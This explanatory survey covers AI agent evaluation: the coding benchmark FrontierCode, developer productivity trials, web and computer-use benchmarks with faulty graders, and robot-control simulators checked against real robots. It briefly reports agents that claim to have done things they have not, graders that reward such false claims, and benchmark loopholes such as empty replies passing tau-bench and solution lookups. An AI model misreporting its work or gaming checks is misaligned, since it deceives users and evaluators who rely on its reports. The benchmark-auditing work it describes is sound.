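Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that tests whether code meets maintainers' standards for merging. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects. Each task took over 40 hours to write. For each one, the maintainer lists blockers, which are requirements a change must meet before it can be merged, and further criteria such as style and readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

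Several of the checks address faults in SWE-bench. If an agent chooses a different function name from the one the tests expect, a language model can adapt the tests so that a correct fix does not fail because of the name. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on the broken code does not detect the bug. Others limit which files and how many lines the agent may change.

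One task was to add a function that a program would use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, so the change would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later edited the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of this one would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

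Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. These averages imply that it scored about 55% on the middle 50 and 87% on the easiest 50. The headline score therefore depends far more on which tasks Cognition includes than on which leading model is tested, and 13.4% should not be read as the share of ordinary programming work that the model could do.

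The maintainers wrote the criteria, but programs and language models apply them. Cognition says any change meeting the criteria would be approved, but its launch post doesn't report how often maintainers agreed with the final grades. The post also describes its main accuracy claim in two ways, as 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and as 81% fewer errors of both kinds. The tasks are private, which protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them as they did SWE-bench.

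Cognition has already revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up solutions on the internet. Version 2.0 followed on 27 October. Artificial Analysis ran it in its own harness, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 42%. With 132 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 4 points, so Claude Opus 5.5's lead could be due to chance.

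### Whether developers work faster

An agent that sometimes writes usable code can still slow a developer down. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the result is unusable, the developer starts again by hand. When half the results are usable, the average time per task is 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, so the agent helps. When only a quarter are usable, the average is 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 65 minutes, which is longer than working alone. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark but maintainers would reject half of its passing changes, only a quarter of its results would be usable, and it would slow this developer down.

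METR measured how AI tools affected developers' speed in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

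The developers had expected AI to save them time, and according to *AI coding tools and productivity*, they still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR (2025) considered this mistaken belief a more robust finding than the slowdown itself, which it suspected might not hold for developers in general. If people misjudge their own speed this badly, surveys of satisfied users are poor evidence that a coding tool saves time.

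The slowdown also contrasts with earlier trials of tools that only suggested the next piece of code. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments at three companies, covering 4,867 developers, and found that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, though the standard error was large, at 10 points. Less experienced developers gained more, so the results may differ from METR's partly because all the developers in METR's trial were experienced and knew the code well.

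METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers used agents that could work alone for a while. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time a task took with AI:

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
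| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results for late 2025 suggest that AI had started to save developers time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made developers more selective.

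A trial can understate how useful AI is if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on 50 of them but makes no difference to the rest. Across all the tasks, AI saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps 30 of the 50 tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is 10 hours out of 70, or 14%.

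METR estimated an overall speedup of 6% in the second trial. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. The first trial probably had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

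Time per task has also become harder to define. Developers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent was running, and that they now chose different tasks. Epoch AI points out that engineers would not have written all of the code from OpenAI's coding agent without AI, so the time needed to write it by hand overstates the time they saved.

### Output at one company

Records of finished work avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to give up AI for a study. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

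Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. By this measure, AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use.

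The remaining growth occurred among both users and non-users, and the data don't establish whether AI caused it. Automatic code reviewers, for example, could have helped both groups. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. It would have shrunk if developers had met the official target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that developers produced more code, but it does not show what the code was worth.

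Gains were much larger in newer projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. A model's benchmark score is the same whichever kind of project it is used in, so the score can't predict this difference. METR's first trial took place in established projects, which may help explain the slowdown it found.

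The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automatic reviews covered 84%, up from 19%.

Reviewers merged 85% of pull requests at the end of the period, compared with 91% before, and they merged those written by AI as often as others. That looks much better than METR's result, but a merge at this company is weaker evidence of quality because developers could revise their code and many reviews were automatic or brief. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but would not reveal code that becomes hard to maintain.

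### From written code to software in use

A merged change is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when AI was less common. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

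| Measure | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the work that people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate how easily AI output can replace that work with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Their estimate is 0.25, which means it replaces it poorly. For a single stage where both count equally, this gives

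*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is the stage's output, *X* is the amount of code coming in and *H* is human effort, all starting at 1. If *X* doubles and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, *Y* can never rise by more than 26%. On this account, most of the gap between commits and releases comes from the workplace, and a model that only wrote code faster would barely reduce it.

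Releases are an imperfect measure, because a developer can put more work into each one instead of releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a larger share of apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

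### What newer models have changed

Most of the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones have closed some of the gaps. In METR's maintainer review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, the part of the gap that better models can fix. In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 developers were 19% slower with AI. Ten of them took part again in late 2025 and were an estimated 18% faster with it. Better models may not explain all of that change, because the ten may differ from the other six and had probably gained experience with the tools.

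The effects in the GitHub data are in the same direction. Completion tools alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches.

He and colleagues found no such pattern at their company, where AI users did not gain more than non-users after any of three model releases. That comparison is weak because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release. It would also miss any improvement that reached everyone at once.

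More capable tools have not brought the growth in releases closer to the growth in code. Completion tools raised releases by 10%, about a quarter of their effect on commits. All three generations of tools together raised releases by 30%, a sixth of their effect on commits. The data from both output studies end before Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra appeared. If these models write code that needs less checking, they could ease the shortage of reviewers. But they scored 46% and 42% on FrontierCode 2.0, so people will probably still have plenty to check on hard tasks.

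## Web agents: easy tasks and faulty grading

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser for its user, for example to compare flights or fill in a form. At each step, the model receives the task, a record of its earlier actions and the current page, as a screenshot or simplified page code. It chooses one action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and the process repeats with the updated page until the agent gives an answer or reaches a step limit. A computer-using agent does the same with a whole desktop, including files and office programs.

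Web agents are harder to grade than coding agents. A shopping task may have several acceptable results and many ways to reach each one, and the website may change from one week to the next.

### Where the tests run and how they judge success

| Benchmark | Setting | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copies of five websites, including a shop and a forum | Mostly rules that check the answer's text, the final web address or the state of the site |
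| WebVoyager | 15 live websites | A language model that sees the screenshots and the agent's final answer |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 live websites | People, or a language model that sees the agent's actions and selected screenshots |
| OSWorld | A desktop on a virtual machine | Programs that check the final state of files and applications |

With copies of websites, benchmark builders can reset a site before each run, and the right answer stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people complete about 78% of WebArena's 812 tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the best agents' score rose from about 14% at WebArena's launch to 61.7% about eighteen months later. But copying a modern website takes so much work that WebArena covers only five.

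Live sites offer more variety, but tasks on them go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection, no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions.

### High scores on easy tasks

By early 2025, the makers of two web agents, OpenAI's Operator and Browser Use, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. To find out how hard its tasks were, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a link from the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. On a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, it succeeded 51% of the time.

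Finding a fact through Google is good enough for a user who wants that fact, but it is no evidence that the agent can set filters, fill in forms or make a booking. Those abilities are why people would want a web agent instead of a search engine.

Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks. They took or adapted 225 from two earlier collections and wrote 75 new ones. A task is easy if a person needs up to 5 steps and hard if they need 11 or more, which makes 83 tasks easy, 143 medium and 74 hard. The simple search agent completed 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including about half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

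Six full agents attempted all 300 tasks. At least two people judged each run from the screenshots and the record of actions, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Success rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

With 300 tasks, the standard error of each score is just under 3 points, so the bottom four agents can't be reliably ranked. Three newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. Operator's lead over Claude Computer Use 3.7 could also be due to chance, and it depends on the mix of tasks, since Claude did better on the easy ones (90.4% to 83.1%).

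The results for Operator and Browser Use are the strongest evidence against WebVoyager. Their makers had reported similar WebVoyager scores, which would have led a buyer to think the two agents were about equally good, but Operator completed twice as many of the new tasks.

Harder tasks explain only part of the fall from 90%. Xue and colleagues also told the agents to start from a given website and not to use Google Search, a shortcut real users would allow. They also used human graders instead of WebVoyager's automatic grader, which agreed with human judges on only 74% to 79% of runs, depending on the language model it used. Its input includes the agent's final answer, and agents sometimes report doing things they have not done. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains Online-Mind2Web, now tells developers to leave agents' own answers out of automatic grading.

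Online-Mind2Web is still easier than real use in one respect, because its builders left out sites with strong bot protection. Its success rate also does not account for time. Operator needed up to 44 minutes for the most challenging tasks, and took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed.

### Faults in the tasks and in the graders

Problems like these are common. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks, including WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the ability being measured, or fail despite having it. Seven had graders whose verdicts did not always match what the agent achieved.

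Their example of faulty tasks comes from τ-bench, which tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the booking database stays unchanged, so an agent that returns only empty replies passes all of them. These tasks make up 38% of the airline section, so that agent would outscore one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

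An airline score is therefore hard to interpret even for an agent that does try. If an agent scored 60% and passed all the impossible requests, it completed only 22 of every 62 possible ones, or 35%. If it scored 60% but failed all the impossible requests by breaking the rules, it completed 60 of every 62 possible ones, or 97%. An airline could distinguish these two agents if possible and impossible requests were scored separately.

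For some questions, WebArena's grader checked only whether the expected text appeared somewhere in the answer. If the right answer were "Tuesday", a reply that listed all seven days would pass. WebArena also used a language model as a judge, and that model accepted empty replies to questions that had no answer. Zhu and colleagues estimated that these faults raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading open agent's score by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so an agent could lose that much only if it would otherwise have completed all 13.

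From these cases and earlier work, they drew up a checklist for benchmark builders. Its main points are:

| Part | What builders should do |
|---|---|
| Tasks and setup | State the versions of all tools. Stop the test if an outside service fails. Clear old data between tasks, and keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them. Freeze the environment. Confirm that every task is solvable, ideally with a program that solves it. Investigate odd results, such as an agent that passes only hard tasks. |
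| Graders that match text | Accept equivalent wording. Handle "not". Reject answers that list every possibility, and make guessing difficult. |
| Language models as graders | Measure their accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. Test whether an agent can manipulate them. |
| Graders that check the final state | Accept every valid result. Look for unwanted changes elsewhere. Make sure that doing nothing, or something trivial, does not pass. |
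| Graders that run code | Check the quality of the tests and how much of the code they cover. |
| Reporting | Publish the tasks and harness, and guard against contamination. Estimate the effect of known faults. Give statistical uncertainty, and results for people and for a trivial agent. |

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking skills. Its grader gave credit for one kind of attack whenever the command "SLEEP" appeared in a database log, even if the command never ran. Fixing this and a second fault removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

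The advice to freeze the environment conflicts with the case for live websites. A frozen copy lets a tester compare this year's agent with last year's, but it leaves out the pop-ups and redesigns that agents encounter in real use. Xue and colleagues use live websites and promise to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty.

### How grading errors change scores and rankings

Let *s* be an agent's true success rate, *f* the share of its failures that the grader passes, and *m* the share of its successes that the grader rejects. The reported score is

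*R* = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

If an agent succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks, and the grader rejects 5% of successes and passes 20% of failures, the grader will pass 38 successes and 12 failures. The reported score is then 50%, and nearly a quarter of the reported successes are failures.

If the error rates are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, the ranking is still correct, because the formula can be rewritten as *R* = *f* + *s*(1 − *m* − *f*), which rises with *s*. With the rates above, an agent that never succeeds scores 20%, and a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7.5.

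A grader can rank the worse agent higher if its error rates differ between agents. Suppose a second agent succeeds on 45% of tasks and reports when it has failed, so the grader passes only 5% of its failures. It also words its answers unusually, so the grader rejects 10% of its successes. Its reported score is 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 43%, which is 7 points below the first agent's score even though the second agent is better. A grader that relies on agents' own accounts would make this kind of mistake, because it favours agents that falsely claim success.

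WebArena's rules produced a real reversal. Xue and colleagues reproduce these success rates from an earlier study, in which experts reviewed the agents' runs:

| Model | Judged by experts | Judged by WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o under the rules, but the experts put GPT-4o ahead by 9 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 78 tasks, so chance could explain that gap. Chance is less likely to explain Claude's 22-point lead over Qwen in the experts' grading, which shrank to about 1 point under the rules. The rules also produced errors in the other direction, since experts rejected 21% of the runs that had passed.

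Such errors can mislead developers as well as buyers. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task version of WebArena and reviewed every run that the automatic grader had failed. Two setups that had tied at 49 successes had 58 and 61 after the review. For one setup, raising the step limit from 15 to 25 had seemed to reduce successes from 49 to 43, but the corrected totals were 58 and 57.

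*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found 23 wrong verdicts (15.3%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task correctly, and in 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no wrong verdicts in its small sample of 24. The review covered only failed runs, so it could find only faults that lower scores.

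Graders based on language models make errors in both directions, and these can cancel out. WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, lists a task's requirements, picks out the important screenshots and then judges whether the agent succeeded. It gave Operator a success rate of 58.3%, only 3 points below the rate from human graders. But its verdicts differed from theirs on 16.3% of the runs, which implies that it passed about 20 failed runs and rejected about 29 successful ones. An accurate total is enough to compare agents, but it doesn't show a user which tasks an agent finished.

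### Repaired versions and recent scores

WebArena now has a repaired version, WebArena-Verified. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), its builders audited the tasks and reference answers and wrote graders that always give the same verdict on the same run. It can still be hard to run. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that was no longer available.

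Some developers fix benchmarks themselves. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a web agent, describes correcting 71 WebArena tasks and replacing text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. These changes may well improve the benchmark, but the agent's score cannot be compared with scores from the original grader.

Online-Mind2Web has a similar problem. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, warns that the same agent can get different scores from people, WebJudge and a developer's own grader. In October 2025 the best score on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%, by GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in one harness and 36.7% in another, a gap that could be due to chance. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that when the harness changes, agents' scores are much harder to predict than their ranking.

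OSWorld's maintainers released a new version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. According to gentic.news, it fixed more than 300 faults, and people score 72.4% on its 369 tasks. By August 2026, the best agent had reached 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

Agents therefore beat people on these tasks, but the tasks are short. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old website, find the right amount among messy receipts and react to an email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks. Faulty grading is a less likely reason for the drop, because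 the builders looked both for wrong work that passed and for correct work that failed. For example, they checked whether an agent could get credit for a driving route when it was asked for a walking route through the same points.

The new benchmark gives two scores: the share of tasks fully completed, and a partial score based on about 27 checks per task. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%. Anthropic later reported that Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of tasks and had a partial score of 77.9%. As with the documents in AA-Paperclip, the stricter full-completion score is the better guide to unsupervised work.

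Even on this benchmark, companies report different scores for the same model. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports 75.4% for Claude Opus 5, which would put it ahead. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading. Steel.dev cautions against comparing Anthropic's results directly with scores from the official settings.

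### Agents on real users' tasks

Arena's leaderboard for agents comes closest to a test on live work because it draws on real users' sessions. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked ahead of GPT-5.5 on that leaderboard but completed none of the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for computer-using agents. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7% on the benchmark as a whole.

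These results are compatible, because an agent can be better than its rivals and still fail at difficult work. Users also tend to bring tasks they expect an agent to manage. The downloads and complaints that Arena counts are closer to a real outcome than a grader's verdict on a screenshot. But a user may download a file before noticing a mistake in it, or complain about a failed booking only after the session has ended.

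## Robot control models: from simulation to physical trials

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot. It receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and usually the arm's current position, and it returns the next small movements of the arm and gripper. The robot makes those movements, the cameras record the result, and the process repeats. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) says that developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on large sets of robot data. Much of that data comes from people steering robot arms by remote control.

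Physical tests are slow and expensive. Each trial needs a working robot, someone to put the objects back in place and someone to score the attempt. In a simulator, a program resets the objects and scores the attempts, and many trials can run at once. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation. The simulation scores help a buyer only if models that succeed in the simulator also succeed on a real robot.

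### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

LIBERO, from 2023, is the most widely used simulated benchmark for these models. In it, a robot arm moves household objects. Developers train a model on demonstrations of the tasks and then usually test it 50 times on each task. Top scores are now close to the maximum. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reported an average of 97.6% in July, 1.1 points above the next model in its comparison, and *ΔWAM* (2026) puts the best reported result at 98.6%.

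These scores are weak evidence of how a model will perform in new situations, because the test tasks are almost the same as the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, scene, objects and goal are identical, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore pass by repeating a movement from its training.

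Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested this by changing one feature of the tasks at a time: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the arrangement of objects. This produced 10,030 new tasks. The table gives success rates for five of the ten models they tested:

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Objects |
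|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% | 31.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 68.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 61.6% | 65.1% | 21.6% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 28.5% |

Some of the changes were slight, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, which could happen if someone bumped its stand. Others were larger, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away. A person steering the arm using the camera's video would also need time to adjust to that.

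The models' ranking changed less than their scores. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus is 0.82. But a buyer who chose UniVLA over π0-FAST for its 10-point lead on LIBERO would have got the model that scored 19 points lower on LIBERO-Plus.

### Signs of memorized movements

Further tests suggested that rewording instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT because the model mostly ignored them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and models often still reached for the original object. π0's success fell by 35 points when the wording changed, so it must have used the instruction in some way.

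Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour in OpenVLA, π0 and the newer π0.5. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks, but their success rates often fell to zero when the researchers moved objects or changed the task slightly. In one test, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. In another, they replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm still picked up the bottle.

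These failures suggest that the models had learned which movement goes with which scene and were not using the object's position. π0.5 did somewhat better, still succeeding 38% of the time on one group of tasks after the objects moved, while the other two models never succeeded on that group.

The weakness comes partly from the training data, because a model that has seen only one camera position does not learn to handle others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate with a changed camera position rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus as a whole, compared with 69.6% for the best model in the original test a year earlier. Developers have therefore reduced a weakness that LIBERO's own scores did not reveal.

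### Checking a simulator against real robots

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO are also simulations, so models' low scores on them don't directly show how those models would perform on real robots. Dong and colleagues found that researchers mostly accept simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO, because of how they are designed. Only a minority of benchmark builders have measured whether the simulated results agree with physical trials.

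Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tested how well results in their simulator, SIMPLER, match results on real robots. They put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, matched the colours of the objects and the arm, and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements accurately. They then ran the same models on the same tasks in the simulator and on real robots, about 1,500 trials in total.

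They compared the two sets of success rates with two measures. The first, Pearson's correlation *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 if the simulated rates rise in a straight line with the real ones. The second, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures how serious the errors in the ranking are:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *V*ᵢⱼ

Here *N* is the number of models. *V*ᵢⱼ is the gap between the real success rates of models *i* and *j* if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and 0 if it ranks them correctly. The formula averages each model's worst error, so the best result is 0.

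Take three models and two simulators:

| Model | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 45% | 25% | 40% |

Simulator 1 ranks B and C in the wrong order, but their real rates are only 5 points apart. The worst errors are 0 for A and 0.05 each for B and C, so the MMRV, which is their mean, is 0.03. Simulator 2 reverses the whole order, and its MMRV is 0.23.

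Simulator 1 also has a high *r*, 0.91, although its success rates are 20 to 30 points too low. Neither *r* nor MMRV is affected by this kind of error, so a buyer can't use either one to judge how often a robot will fail. Pearson's *r* also depends on how much the models differ, and one very poor model can produce a high *r* even if the simulator can't rank the others. MMRV, by contrast, is kept low by a small spread. If all the real rates lie within 5 points of each other, it can't exceed 0.05, even for a simulator that ranks the models at random.

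For six models on three tasks, SIMPLER had an average *r* of 0.92 and an average MMRV of 0.056. Li and colleagues also tried ranking the models by how closely they reproduced recorded demonstrations, which gave an *r* of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. SIMPLER was clearly more accurate, but the models were fairly easy to rank because three of the six were the same model at different stages of training, including one from the very beginning.

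A simulator that predicts real performance well for one set of models may not do so for another. *AutoEval* (2025) found that in the SIMPLER simulator, a model called Open-π0 performed very poorly at putting a toy eggplant in a sink, yet it did the task well on a real robot. The remaining flaws in the simulated images and physics affect models differently, so a buyer of a new kind of model can't rely on a check of the simulator that used older models.

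Agreement also depends on the tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports separate simulated and physical tests that had some models in common. InternVLA-A1 came second of 10 on real robots but 17th of 30 in simulation. For the five models with the best physical scores, the rank correlation between the two tests is zero, although π0.5 led the group in both. The tests used different tasks, and two of the three physical robots did not appear in the simulation. Most physical success rates were also so low that chance could have changed the order.

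### RoboArena: blind comparisons at seven universities

Physical tests avoid the flaws of simulators, but a laboratory usually has only one or two robots and a few test scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread physical testing across seven academic institutions that owned the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two models one after the other from the same starting position. A server picks the models at random, and the evaluator does not know which they are. The evaluator then scores each model's progress from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why.

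The researchers collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven models and turned the evaluators' preferences into a ranking, using an extended Bradley-Terry model that accounts for differences between tasks. To check this ranking, evaluators also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials, and the models' average progress across these trials gave a reference ranking. RoboArena's ranking matched the reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

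This check favours RoboArena because two sevenths of the trials behind the reference ranking are the ones RoboArena used, and all the reference trials used tasks that its evaluators chose. The result shows that testing on many varied tasks predicts performance on those tasks better than testing on 17 other tasks does. That is still useful to someone who wants a robot for varied work, but a factory with one repetitive job might learn more from a fixed test.

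RoboArena's votes are easier to trust than votes on chat answers, because evaluators can see whether the robot completed its task, such as putting a cup in the sink. Their votes still depended partly on taste, since they often gave two models the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

Builders of simulators now use RoboArena to check their rankings. *MESA* (2026), a simulated benchmark, ranked models in broadly the same order as RoboArena, but with two in the middle swapped. *MESA* had retrained the models on simulated data for this comparison. When it tested versions trained on real data, their success rates were too low to rank them reliably. The agreement therefore concerns the models' designs and has not been shown for the real-data versions that a buyer would use.

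### Learned world models as test environments

Building a simulated copy of every scene by hand takes a lot of work, and ordinary simulators handle soft objects such as towels poorly. In 2026, many researchers instead tried a learned world model, which is a video model that predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. The control model acts on the predicted images, and a person or language model judges from the video whether it succeeded.

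*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest match with physical trials. Its world model predicted the results of six RoboArena models in 90 sessions each, with an *r* of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. However, the world model received the first image and the complete sequence of actions, so the control models did not have to react to the predicted video, as they would if the world model replaced the physical trial.

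*AnyRank* (2026) used a different world model to test seven RoboArena models in 40 scenes. The world model's predictions correlated well with real performance, but only because one model, PG-Bin, was much worse than the rest. The predictions were a poor guide to the order of the other six models, and twenty separate physical trials per model were no better at ranking them.

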